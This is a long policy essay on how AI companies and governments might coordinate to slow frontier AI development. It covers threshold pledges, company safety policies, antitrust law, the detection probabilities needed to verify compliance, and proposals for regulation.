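A single threshold for everybody may be unnecessary. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) let each person choose a number k and say "I will contribute if at least k people contribute in total". A computer then finds the largest group whose conditions can all hold at once. If all five companies ask for five, all five slow. If four ask for four and the fifth refuses, those four slow. A company that fears exploitation can ask for all five, and if everyone keeps their word, it can never be worse off than if nobody had slowed.

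*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) reports an experiment with 195 participants, mostly students, in groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, participants either kept 10 points or put them into a project, and each contribution gave 6 points to every member of the group. Some groups could make conditional offers, while the others could only contribute or refuse. In the second half of the experiment, 93 percent contributed in the groups with conditional offers, compared with 60 percent in the others.

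In a harder version, each person had a one-in-five chance of gaining nothing from the project, and only that person knew whether they would gain. Among those who did stand to gain, the rates were 81 and 53 percent. This is encouraging because willing participants often cooperated even when others had nothing to gain, whereas a single company that saw no benefit in slowing would block a pledge that required everyone to join.

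Some participants still free-rode, though. When four people contributed and one didn't, the four could have threatened to stop unless the fifth joined, but if they had carried out the threat, they would have lost the gains they already had. Cooperation also fell sharply in the last rounds of the harder version. Reischmann attributes this partly to participants who tried to free-ride on cooperating groups, and found that two departures were usually enough to make contributions collapse completely.

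A company can also choose how much to slow down, such as by delaying a model one month or six. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2019), in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, let people offer to contribute an amount they chose if total contributions reached a level they chose. When everyone knew what the project was worth to the others, almost 80 percent of outcomes were efficient, meaning no one could have been made better off without making someone else worse off.

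The larger difference between these experiments and AI is that the computer collected every contribution that fell due, whereas companies would have to carry out their own promises. Even if a threshold gives them a reason to sign, they still need a reason to comply. In the five-company example, a signer that secretly kept racing would save 6 and lose only 2.

### What AI companies have promised

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known early promise that depended on a rival's progress. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

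The clause applies only if OpenAI is behind a rival it approves of, and OpenAI decides whether the rival is careful enough and close enough to success. It is therefore not a promise to slow down if others do. If two careful companies were equally close to success, neither would have to stop, even if both had made the same promise. OpenAI does not appear to have ever invoked the clause.

A more developed proposal came in 2023 from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out five steps:

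1. Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, along with similar models, and withholds related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the safeguards meet an agreed standard.

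Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The weakest relies on public pressure. In the second, developers sign a contract with financial penalties, though a company could pay the penalty and carry on. In the third, all the developers hire the same auditor, which tests their models and tells the others when one fails. The fourth puts the duty into law. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor particularly promising, but expected developers might join only if their main competitors did. The scheme therefore needs something like a threshold pledge to get started.

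Alaga and Schuett don't define which capabilities should trigger a pause or which models count as similar. They also warn that if developers use different auditors, a company that is behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

They recommended that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four leading developers had founded that year, make a pausing commitment a condition of membership. The companies instead kept writing their own safety policies. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after discovering how good Astra was at hacking. That resembles the second of the five steps, but OpenAI had no agreement with its rivals that would have triggered the third.

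Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments and has since joined Anthropic, made the case for them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Tying safeguards to a model's capabilities lets people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive still agree on what to do if they arrive. By then, sixteen companies had said they intended to write policies of this kind.

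Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long. He hoped they would serve as prototypes for regulation, perhaps within about two years. In the meantime, he suggested, companies could include an "escape clause" in their promises, allowing them to stop complying if a noncompliant developer was close to building a more capable model.

Statements by company heads are closer in form to a threshold pledge. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. He set the most demanding threshold, unanimity, which any one country could defeat. The statement also commits him to very little, because he did not list the parties, set a date or say what evidence would count. A useful version would say which companies have to pause, for how long and who would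 confirm it.

In September, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded more concretely to Amodei's promise to admit embedded evaluators by saying that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This shows that one company's promise can prompt another's, at least when keeping it doesn't require either company to slow down.

### When a condition lowers safeguards

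Most of the conditional clauses that companies have written into their safety policies work in the opposite direction from a threshold pledge, releasing a company from a duty when its rivals do less. Under OpenAI's 2025 clause, for example, the company "may adjust" its requirements in response to a less careful rival.

80,000 Hours paraphrases this rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well". This leaves out four conditions that OpenAI lists in its summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also acknowledge its adjustment publicly, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

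These are real limits, and the public acknowledgement is valuable because it would let outsiders see the change. But OpenAI applies the limits to itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership approves or rejects safety recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The *Preparedness Framework* still matters because OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements, calls it the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

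Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, no longer promises a pause if the company lacks a significant lead over its competitors. If two companies with this condition were level, neither would have to pause, however dangerous their models were. A company with a significant lead would have to pause only until its lead was no longer significant. Since several developers are usually close together at the frontier, a policy with this condition may rarely require a pause.

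Both companies have a serious reason for such clauses, which Karnofsky explained in 2024 more fully than Kaplan later did when defending Anthropic's change of policy. It is very hard to hold every developer to the same rules, and rules that bind only some put the responsible ones at a disadvantage. If only the careful companies stop, the careless ones will build the most capable models. A company that expects to break a strict promise under pressure also does better to say so in advance.

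The least careful developer can set the standard for everybody. Suppose its unsafe model creates a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. Four developers that had been more careful then relax their safeguards, and each adds 0.2 percentage points. Each of the four can say, fairly plausibly, that its own contribution is small next to the existing danger, but together they raise the total annual risk to 1.8 percent.

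The strength of the excuse depends on the danger. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, similar help from a second model may add little. But if the danger is a model escaping human control, one company's unsafe model does nothing to reduce the harm that another's could do. A general permission to relax when rivals do is therefore too broad. It would be more defensible for misuse that another model already makes possible than for loss of control.

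Threatening to weaken safeguards in response to a rival's actions can sometimes support cooperation, as the threat to race does in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the threat works only on a rival that the response would hurt, and a developer that cares little about safety may lose nothing when OpenAI weakens its safeguards. In its summary, OpenAI also does not promise to strengthen its safeguards if its rivals strengthen theirs. Such a promise would give rivals something to gain by being more careful.

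### The antitrust objection

Companies that agreed to slow down together might break competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among rivals to delay better products looks much like one. A good motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court rejected this defence.

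Threshold pledges are especially exposed to antitrust claims. Competitors may lawfully make the same decision independently, but a signature that takes effect only when rivals sign is evidence that they decided together. Even a public offer can lead to an antitrust case. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to signal that he would end a price war if his rival did too. That case was about prices, and an offer to delay a dangerous model would be easier to defend, but company lawyers are likely to see a similar risk.

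One reply to the antitrust objection is to have each company make a separate agreement with a third party. Alaga and Schuett imagine that individual agreements with the Frontier Model Forum would avoid the problem, though they say they are not antitrust experts. They also suggest that a shared auditor could pass on warnings so that developers needn't contact each other. Their view is probably too optimistic for a pledge to slow down, because American courts can find that competitors have agreed with each other if they join a common plan through an intermediary, each knowing that the others are being asked to join. The arrangement looks safer for sharing test results than for fixing the pace of development.

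Another reply is that companies can do much without special permission. ABC News reported that Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. He is right about measures that a company can take alone, including admitting evaluators. But an agreement with his rivals on how fast to improve their models might still be unlawful, and that is closer to what Amodei has in mind when he calls for limits on the rate of progress.

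The most reliable way to avoid antitrust problems is for a government to authorise the pledge or impose the duty itself. Alaga and Schuett note that other industries have received antitrust exemptions on matters of public importance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the US government used the Defense Production Act to give companies some protection from antitrust claims while they coordinated the supply of medical equipment. If a regulator ordered every developer to pause after a failed test, as in Alaga and Schuett's fourth version, the companies wouldn't need to agree with each other. Amodei also wants the US government to help the companies coordinate. But the pledge would then depend on the government as well as the companies, and ABC News lists opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

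## The case for settling verification first

Even if every developer signed a pledge to slow down, each could still gain by secretly carrying on. People who want to settle verification first therefore conclude that serious limits should bind only once the parties can detect a breach in time to respond. Until then, they would prioritize developing ways to check compliance over securing more pledges.

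*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter signed by AI company employees in July, calls for tools before limits. Its only request is that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, and it doesn't propose a limit, a date or a particular tool. The signatories, who include Amodei and senior scientists at OpenAI and Meta, feared that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results.

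They also disagree about what should come next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants to coordinate to slow the race down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. All three could sign because building a tool commits nobody to using it. For the same reason, the signatures are weak evidence that any company would slow down.

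*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, turned the request into a work programme. The pacing it describes is itself conditional. Governments and companies would agree in advance on which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. A company that crossed a threshold would then have incentives to move staff and chips into safety research or new uses for existing models. Fist and colleagues do not argue that the risks justify this yet.

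Fist and colleagues make 23 recommendations, six of which concern verification. They want a consortium, led jointly by industry and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to decide what the parties must be able to check and by when. The consortium would provide test hardware, offer prizes and build a pilot data centre that outsiders could fully verify. In one proposed contest, teams would make mock agreements and win money for cheating unnoticed or for proving that another team had cheated. Two government science agencies would fund further research, and intelligence agencies would learn to find and monitor foreign AI chips without the other country's help. Fist and colleagues also want the US–China dialogue to cover which verification methods each government might use.

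They think much work remains. By some optimistic measures, they write, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of verification. Governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down, so an attempt to pace AI development could become a pause.

Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in demand for it. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, it says it wants developers to be able to prove narrow claims about their chips, such as that a data centre is only running finished models, not training new ones. It wants more teams to work on this, and it wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

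That last request shows a problem with strictly settling verification first. Engineers need to know roughly what the limits will be before they can build the tools to check them. The parties would therefore have to draft the limits and their verification together, even if the limits didn't take effect until the tools worked.

### How much detection is enough

Suppose each round of cooperation is worth c more to a party than a round of racing. Cheating brings it an extra g in the round it cheats. Inspectors discover the cheating with probability p, and if they do, the agreement ends for good. The party gives each round d times the weight of the round before.

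The cooperation still to come is worth dc + d²c + d³c and so on, which adds up to dc/(1 − d). By cheating once, the party gains g and loses that amount with probability p. Cheating does not pay if

p ≥ g(1 − d)/(dc).

The same condition rules out cheating in every round, because a party that can't profit from cheating once can't profit from cheating repeatedly.

| Gain from cheating (g) | Value of a round (c) | Weight on the next round (d) | Detection probability required |
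|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The first row might describe a promise to give notice of large training runs. A party gains little by breaking it, so inspectors who caught one breach in eighteen would be good enough. The third row might describe a long pause, which needs much better inspectors. Once g exceeds 9, even certain detection won't deter cheating, because a party gains more by cheating than the 9 that future cooperation is worth.

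A deeper commitment doesn't always need better verification. In the fourth row, both g and c are twice as large as in the second, and the required probability stays at 0.33. The required probability rises only if g grows faster than c. That seems likely for AI, since a company that trains in secret while its rivals stand still might gain a lead it could never get in an open race. The main reason to doubt this is that the secret training run might also cause the disaster the pause is meant to prevent. A party that believed it might would estimate a much lower g.

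The last row shows how much depends on patience. A company that expects the race to end soon, or a government that expects to lose the next election, cares less about future rounds, so it needs closer monitoring. Neither c nor g is known for any real AI agreement, so the formula is more useful for comparing commitments than for setting an inspection target.

### False alarms and forgiveness

The formula assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest party. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) make the same assumption in their model, but they note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, because a party might comply and still be punished.

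Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse an honest party in 5 percent of rounds, and any accusation ends the agreement. With c = 1 and d = 0.9, the agreement is then worth 6.9 to an honest party at the outset instead of 10, so a cheat has less to lose. Cheating also adds less to the risk of a breakdown, since honest parties already run some risk. If f is the false-alarm rate and p is the total chance that a cheat faces an accusation, the condition becomes

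p ≥ f + g(1 − d(1 − f))/(dc).

For g = 3, the required p rises from 0.33 to about 0.53. For g = 6, it rises from 0.67 to just over 1, so the agreement would fail even if inspectors caught every cheat. A false-alarm rate that sounds tolerable can therefore rule out a deep commitment.

The parties can limit the damage by responding less drastically. Under the simplest rule, tit for tat, each side copies what the other appeared to do in the last round. One false alarm then starts a feud: A races because it thinks B did, B races in reply the next month, and they keep alternating. If each lets one apparent breach in three pass, the feud ends after two acts of retaliation on average, but a real cheat also goes unpunished a third of the time.

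Another way to forgive is to suspend the agreement for a fixed period and then resume it. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose firms can't tell whether prices fell because a member cheated or because demand was weak. Whenever the price falls too far, the firms fight a price war for a set time. They do this even though nobody has cheated, because without the price wars some firm would cheat.

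The table compares four responses when g = 3 and inspectors wrongly accuse an honest party in 5 percent of rounds.

| Response to an accusation | Value of the agreement to an honest party | Detection probability required |
|---|---|---|
| End the agreement | 6.9 | 0.53 |
| Suspend it for 12 rounds | 7.6 | 0.66 |
| Suspend it for 6 rounds | 8.3 | 0.91 |
| End it only if a second inspection agrees | 9.8 | 0.59 for each inspection |

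Shorter suspensions do less harm to honest parties but require better inspectors, and a suspension of five rounds or fewer would not deter cheating at all. Adding the second inspection works much better. Two independent inspections would both wrongly accuse an honest party only once in 400 rounds, and each would need to be only slightly better at catching cheats than a single inspection would. But their errors must be independent. Running the same faulty sensor twice would achieve little, and a cheat could use the time before the second visit to hide the evidence.

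Proportionate responses follow the same logic. An odd power reading might lead to a request for an explanation, missing chips to a delay in the next stage, and a secret training run to a snapback. Officials may also be more willing to report a minor breach if doing so won't end the treaty. But mild penalties require good detection. Even without false alarms, if a breach is worth 0.5 and the penalty is one lost round, inspectors have to catch it 56 percent of the time to deter it, compared with 6 percent if discovery ends the agreement. A party could decide that cheating is worthwhile if the penalty is small and rarely imposed.

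### Finding a breach in time

The formula assumes that a party that inspectors catch cheating still wants the agreement. After breakout it no longer does, so only the chance of catching it before then matters.

If inspectors have a 20 percent chance of detecting a violation each month, a violation that takes 12 months has a 7 percent chance of going undetected (0.8¹²). One that takes only three months has a 51 percent chance (0.8³). To reduce that to 7 percent, inspectors would need a 59 percent chance of detection each month.

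Suppose cooperation is worth 10 to a party, a permanent lead is worth 50, and getting caught leaves it with nothing. Cheating is then the better choice if the chance of escape is above one fifth. Inspectors with a one-in-five chance of catching a cheat each month would deter a party that needs twelve months to gain the lead, but not one that needs three. Slow responses weaken deterrence further. If the other parties take two months to agree on what to do, the inspectors must catch the three-month cheat in its first month, and they would miss it four times out of five.

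Breakout time can also shrink during an agreement, as in Gan's illustration of two countries that keep adding chips while they pause. If inspectors had a 20 percent chance of detecting cheating each month, Gan's follower would have a 7 percent chance of escaping detection if it cheated at the start, 15 percent after one year and 28 percent after two. With the payoffs above, an agreement that deterred cheating when it began would stop deterring it in less than two years. To hold the chance of escape at 7 percent, the inspectors would have to raise their monthly detection rate to about 37 percent over those two years. So even if the parties settle verification before they sign, they have to keep improving it afterwards or limit the growth in chips as well.

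The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, faces a similar problem. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. It then sets a timeliness goal for detecting the loss of that much material. The standard goals are one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for these materials in spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment.

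These goals are based on the principle that detection should take about as long as converting the material into bomb components. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes IAEA guidance that inspectors should assume the state has already built the facilities it needs, tested the process and made the other parts of the bomb. They can accept slower detection in a state where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. But the goals don't always meet the standard. The agency estimates that a state could convert plutonium metal in seven to ten days, so a monthly check could come too late.

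An AI agreement could define its own significant quantity as an amount of hidden compute. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs roughly 10^21 operations in a month of training. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the cap in the earlier two-company example, would take about a million chip-months. A violator with 100,000 hidden chips would need ten months, and one with 500,000 would need two. Following the IAEA's approach, inspectors would assume that the violator had its code, data and staff ready.

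This quantity would keep shrinking. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Fist and colleagues say that efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, the violator with 100,000 chips could do in one month what would have taken ten months the year before, and its chance of escaping detection would rise from 11 percent to 80 percent. A pause that also slowed efficiency research would slow this change, but inspectors would find it very hard to monitor research that needs only a few people and a modest number of chips.

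### What inspectors might learn

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman explain why governments resist better inspection, even though it lets honest parties prove that they are honest. Inspectors who look closely enough to find a violation may also find secrets that would help their own government in a war or an arms race. An agreement therefore has to let the inspecting side see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

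For example, suppose the agreement is worth 10 to the inspecting side, and complete access would reveal secrets worth 40. Both the chance of detection and the value of the secrets revealed rise in proportion to access. The inspected side can then safely allow at most 25 percent access, which reveals secrets worth 10. If g = 3 and there are no false alarms, deterring cheating requires 33 percent access, so no deal is possible. If careful procedures halve the value of the secrets revealed, the safe limit rises to 50 percent, and any level of access from 33 to 50 percent works. But a deeper commitment with g = 6 would require 67 percent access, which is still above the limit.

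Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that closer monitoring is necessary when cheating is likely to succeed quickly or would greatly shift the balance of power. Secret AI development could meet both conditions. But they show that if there were no secrets to protect, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Open access could reveal cheating immediately, and the other side could respond just as it would have without an agreement. Inspectors with enough access could therefore, in principle, overcome the problem of a short breakout time, but that access might expose too many of the inspected side's secrets.

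Iraq is their most striking example. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors who wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office. The United States took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons, but Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The Special Security Office also protected Saddam, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing whether giving in to the inspectors would threaten the regime.

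This weakens the idea that admitting inspectors is a good signal of honesty, since a government that refuses them may simply have other things to hide. In AI, these could include model weights, training methods, military work in the same data centre or customers' data. A government might also want to hide weakness. Coe and Vaynman found that Britain opposed inspections between the world wars partly because its stocks of war material were low. A country whose AI programme was further behind than its rivals believed might object for the same reason.

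The trade-off also affects which limits are possible. Between the wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily see under construction, but not aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making military ones. Coe and Vaynman make a similar comparison between warships and cyber weapons. A large data centre is visible, like a battleship, but the jobs its chips are running may look much alike from outside. A cap on the number of large data centres should therefore be easier to check without entering them than a rule about how they may be used.

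Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence is strongest where officials' records show them worrying about secrets, as in Iraq and Britain. It is harder to tell how many agreements failed mainly because of that worry, because governments may also have disliked the limits themselves and used inspection as a convenient objection.

A third party could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether each side is complying. Both sides would then have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret, which Iraq had good reason to doubt. Amodo's narrow claims would do part of this job with a device that could confirm what a data centre was doing without revealing the weights or the data. But the inspected side would also have to trust the device. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that American involvement in developing the technology might make other governments trust it less, but they put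 speed ahead of international participation. That may be a mistake for a tool meant to convince China. Joint testing would slow the work down, but the equipment is useless if one side refuses to install it.

### The cost of waiting

The obvious objection to settling verification first is that the tools will never be perfect, so a government that doesn't want an agreement can always ask for better ones. Coe and Vaynman recount that American negotiators in the early 1980s demanded nuclear inspections so intrusive that the US government later decided it could not accept them itself. Scher and colleagues warn that waiting is also likely to make monitoring harder.

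This is a good argument against waiting for perfection, but deterrence doesn't require it. With the numbers above, a 6 percent chance of detection is enough to deter governments from breaking a promise to share notices of training runs, and ordinary intelligence work might already provide that. Governments could accept such promises now and hold back only the deeper ones. Fist and colleagues allow for something like this. They accept that rapid progress may force governments to make a deal before the tools are ready, and in that case they expect intelligence agencies to do much of the checking.

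Verification may not be the main obstacle. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, an essay from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that adversaries must be open to a deal before it makes sense to work out how to enforce one. This seems true of the United States and China at present, given Trump's remark that a country in the lead does not open up its work to others. But a president who believes cheating would go unnoticed has no reason to be open to a deal, and working verification tools would remove that excuse. They are worth building even if nobody is ready to use them, though it would be unwise to expect them to produce an agreement on their own.

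Better verification tools can also make cooperation harder for a while. In *Import AI 468*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic who signed the letter, describes a model from researchers at MIT and Columbia in which two companies race while the danger of disaster grows. Each company would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. If confirmation takes six months, waiting means six more months of danger, so a company that has some trust in its rival may prefer to stop at once. If confirmation takes a few weeks, waiting adds little danger, and both may wait for each other. Stopping becomes self-enforcing only when detection is faster still. The effect appears at middling levels of trust. It suggests that partial improvements in verification may not bring proportional benefits, and that an agreement shouldn't let either side delay its own first step until it has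 seen the other's.

Settling verification first need not mean endless delay, because people can often do what the technology can't yet do. Inspectors can live at a data centre, watch the entrances, count the chips and check that the machines are off. Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States could in principle have covered Iraq with inspectors for far less than the war cost. Inspection would probably be affordable for AI too, since the largest data centres are few and expensive compared with the wages of the people who would watch them. But inspectors can't visit sites they don't know about, so Fist and colleagues want intelligence agencies to look for hidden chips.

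But physical access worsens the trade-off with secrecy, because a person inside a data centre may learn much more than a meter that reports a single fact. It also works best for crude limits, since inspectors can confirm that a building full of chips has no power far more easily than that it is running only permitted workloads. Governments that wanted to act before the tools were ready could therefore check a shutdown more reliably than a slowdown. This is a problem for advocates of pacing, because a shutdown would cost companies more and give a secret violator more to gain.

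## The case against relying on conditional bargains

Small steps, threshold pledges and better inspections can help willing parties cooperate, but none binds a party that refuses to join. Sceptics disagree about what to rely on instead. Some want a law, and others would keep racing, threaten rivals' projects or ban the most dangerous technology outright.

### Replacing the bargain with a law

Amodei argued in September 2026 that regulating every American frontier developer would be the most effective way to pace AI. A law, he wrote in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". In his second pacing essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined five principles for such a law. According to the summaries in HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, and the Spanish-language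 news site Diario TI, they are:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
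3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators, from the government or from organisations it licenses, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. For "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would probably be exempt.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. It would block models that crossed a threshold without them, even if they posed no imminent danger.

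The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei prefers the fifth principle to a cap on compute, but he proposes no figures for the thresholds.

He wants all this to be compulsory because one company that breaks its promises could be enough to endanger the public, and careful companies can't undo the harm, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* adds that insurance and compensation funds assume someone can pay for the damage afterwards. Nobody can do that after an existential catastrophe, so the rules have to work beforehand. A law can also change the payoffs directly, like the fine in the prisoner's dilemma, so that a company no longer has to guess what its rivals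 will do.

The best reply is that a law can replace a bargain only where one government has power over all the parties. No legislature can bind both the United States and China, so the two governments would still need an agreement. A domestic law would make that agreement easier to keep, because a president who lacks the power to make American companies slow down can't credibly promise that they will. International coordination comes first in AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, but the group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation. The law would then be the first stage of an international bargain.

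Legislation may also arrive too late. Amodei accepts this and says companies should work together on voluntary standards in the meantime, in a passage from the September essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as Michael Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, but President Trump could veto what they pass. The proposed bills are also weaker than Amodei's outline. The bipartisan Frontier Act, introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary restrict a company's work only if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

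Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported did not attempt what Amodei's essay describes. Common Dreams (2026) reports that the bill, an October draft, would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm. OpenAI's rival proposal, published hours after the essay, relies on standards that companies would agree among themselves. Even people who prefer a law may therefore have to depend on voluntary commitments for some time.

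### Losing the lead, or protecting it

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, thinks Amodei's proposals would mainly help Anthropic. In October 2025 he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) recounts. Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. This could happen here because, as Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) explains, a company that accepts a burden gains nothing from it commercially until the state imposes the same burden on its rivals. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a developer with billions in revenue will hardly notice, but a start-up with a budget of $100 million loses half of it.

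On 17 October 2026, Sacks wrote that an Anthropic-written draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His best evidence is the draft's definition of a frontier model, which covered models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate, from 30 November, that leading models use about 100 times as much. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^21 FLOP per month, so a run of 10^25 takes 10,000 chip-months. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $15 million, which many start-ups could raise. A run of 10^27, the scale Sacks attributes to leading models, would cost about $1.5 billion.

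Amodei says he wants rules that fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. A threshold of 10^27 that rose with the frontier would fit that aim much better than the draft did. Sacks's criticism is a good reason to change the threshold, but it doesn't show that companies above it should be free to race.

Sacks also disputes that the evaluators are independent. In a post on 13 September 2026, he described METR, the nonprofit that Amodei had named as a possible embedded evaluator, as "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". This would be a serious problem for a conditional commitment, because a rival won't decide whether to restrain itself based on the findings of an evaluator it distrusts. Amodei's suggestion that evaluators could come directly from the government partly addresses this objection.

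In the same post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for Washington. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". If he is right about the duopoly, this is an argument for a conditional commitment with only two parties, though the antitrust problem would remain. But Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so two companies that stopped for a year could both lose their lead to a third.

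Sacks and Trump both worry more about China. In August 2026 Sacks said of a proposed body that would test and approve models before release, "China's gonna win if we do this." In September he wrote that China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement". Trump answered that month's calls for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 14 September he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" if strongly implemented. That is hard to reconcile with Sacks's objection that the rules would entrench the leading companies, since the same rules can't also ruin them.

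The Chinese government also rejected Amodei's September essay. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to HotAir. But Amodei had called for export controls against China as well as a slowdown, so the response is poor evidence of what China would do if the United States offered to slow down in return for Chinese restraint. Other evidence is mixed. China's own AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend toward recursive self-improvement, yet 33 researchers from Chinese companies and universities published a road map for achieving it in the same month as Amodei's essay.

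How much a slowdown would harm the United States depends on how long it lasts and how large the American lead is. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose a developer produces two new generations of models a year and makes no progress during a 90-day wait after each. It would lose about six months of progress a year, so a six-month lead would be gone in a year if China didn't slow down. With one generation a year, a 60-day wait and a twelve-month lead, the lead would last six years. Developers could also keep working with their older models during the wait, which would reduce the loss.

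In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has a large enough lead over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. These are mainly chip controls, which make a slowdown at home safer but a bargain with Beijing harder to reach.

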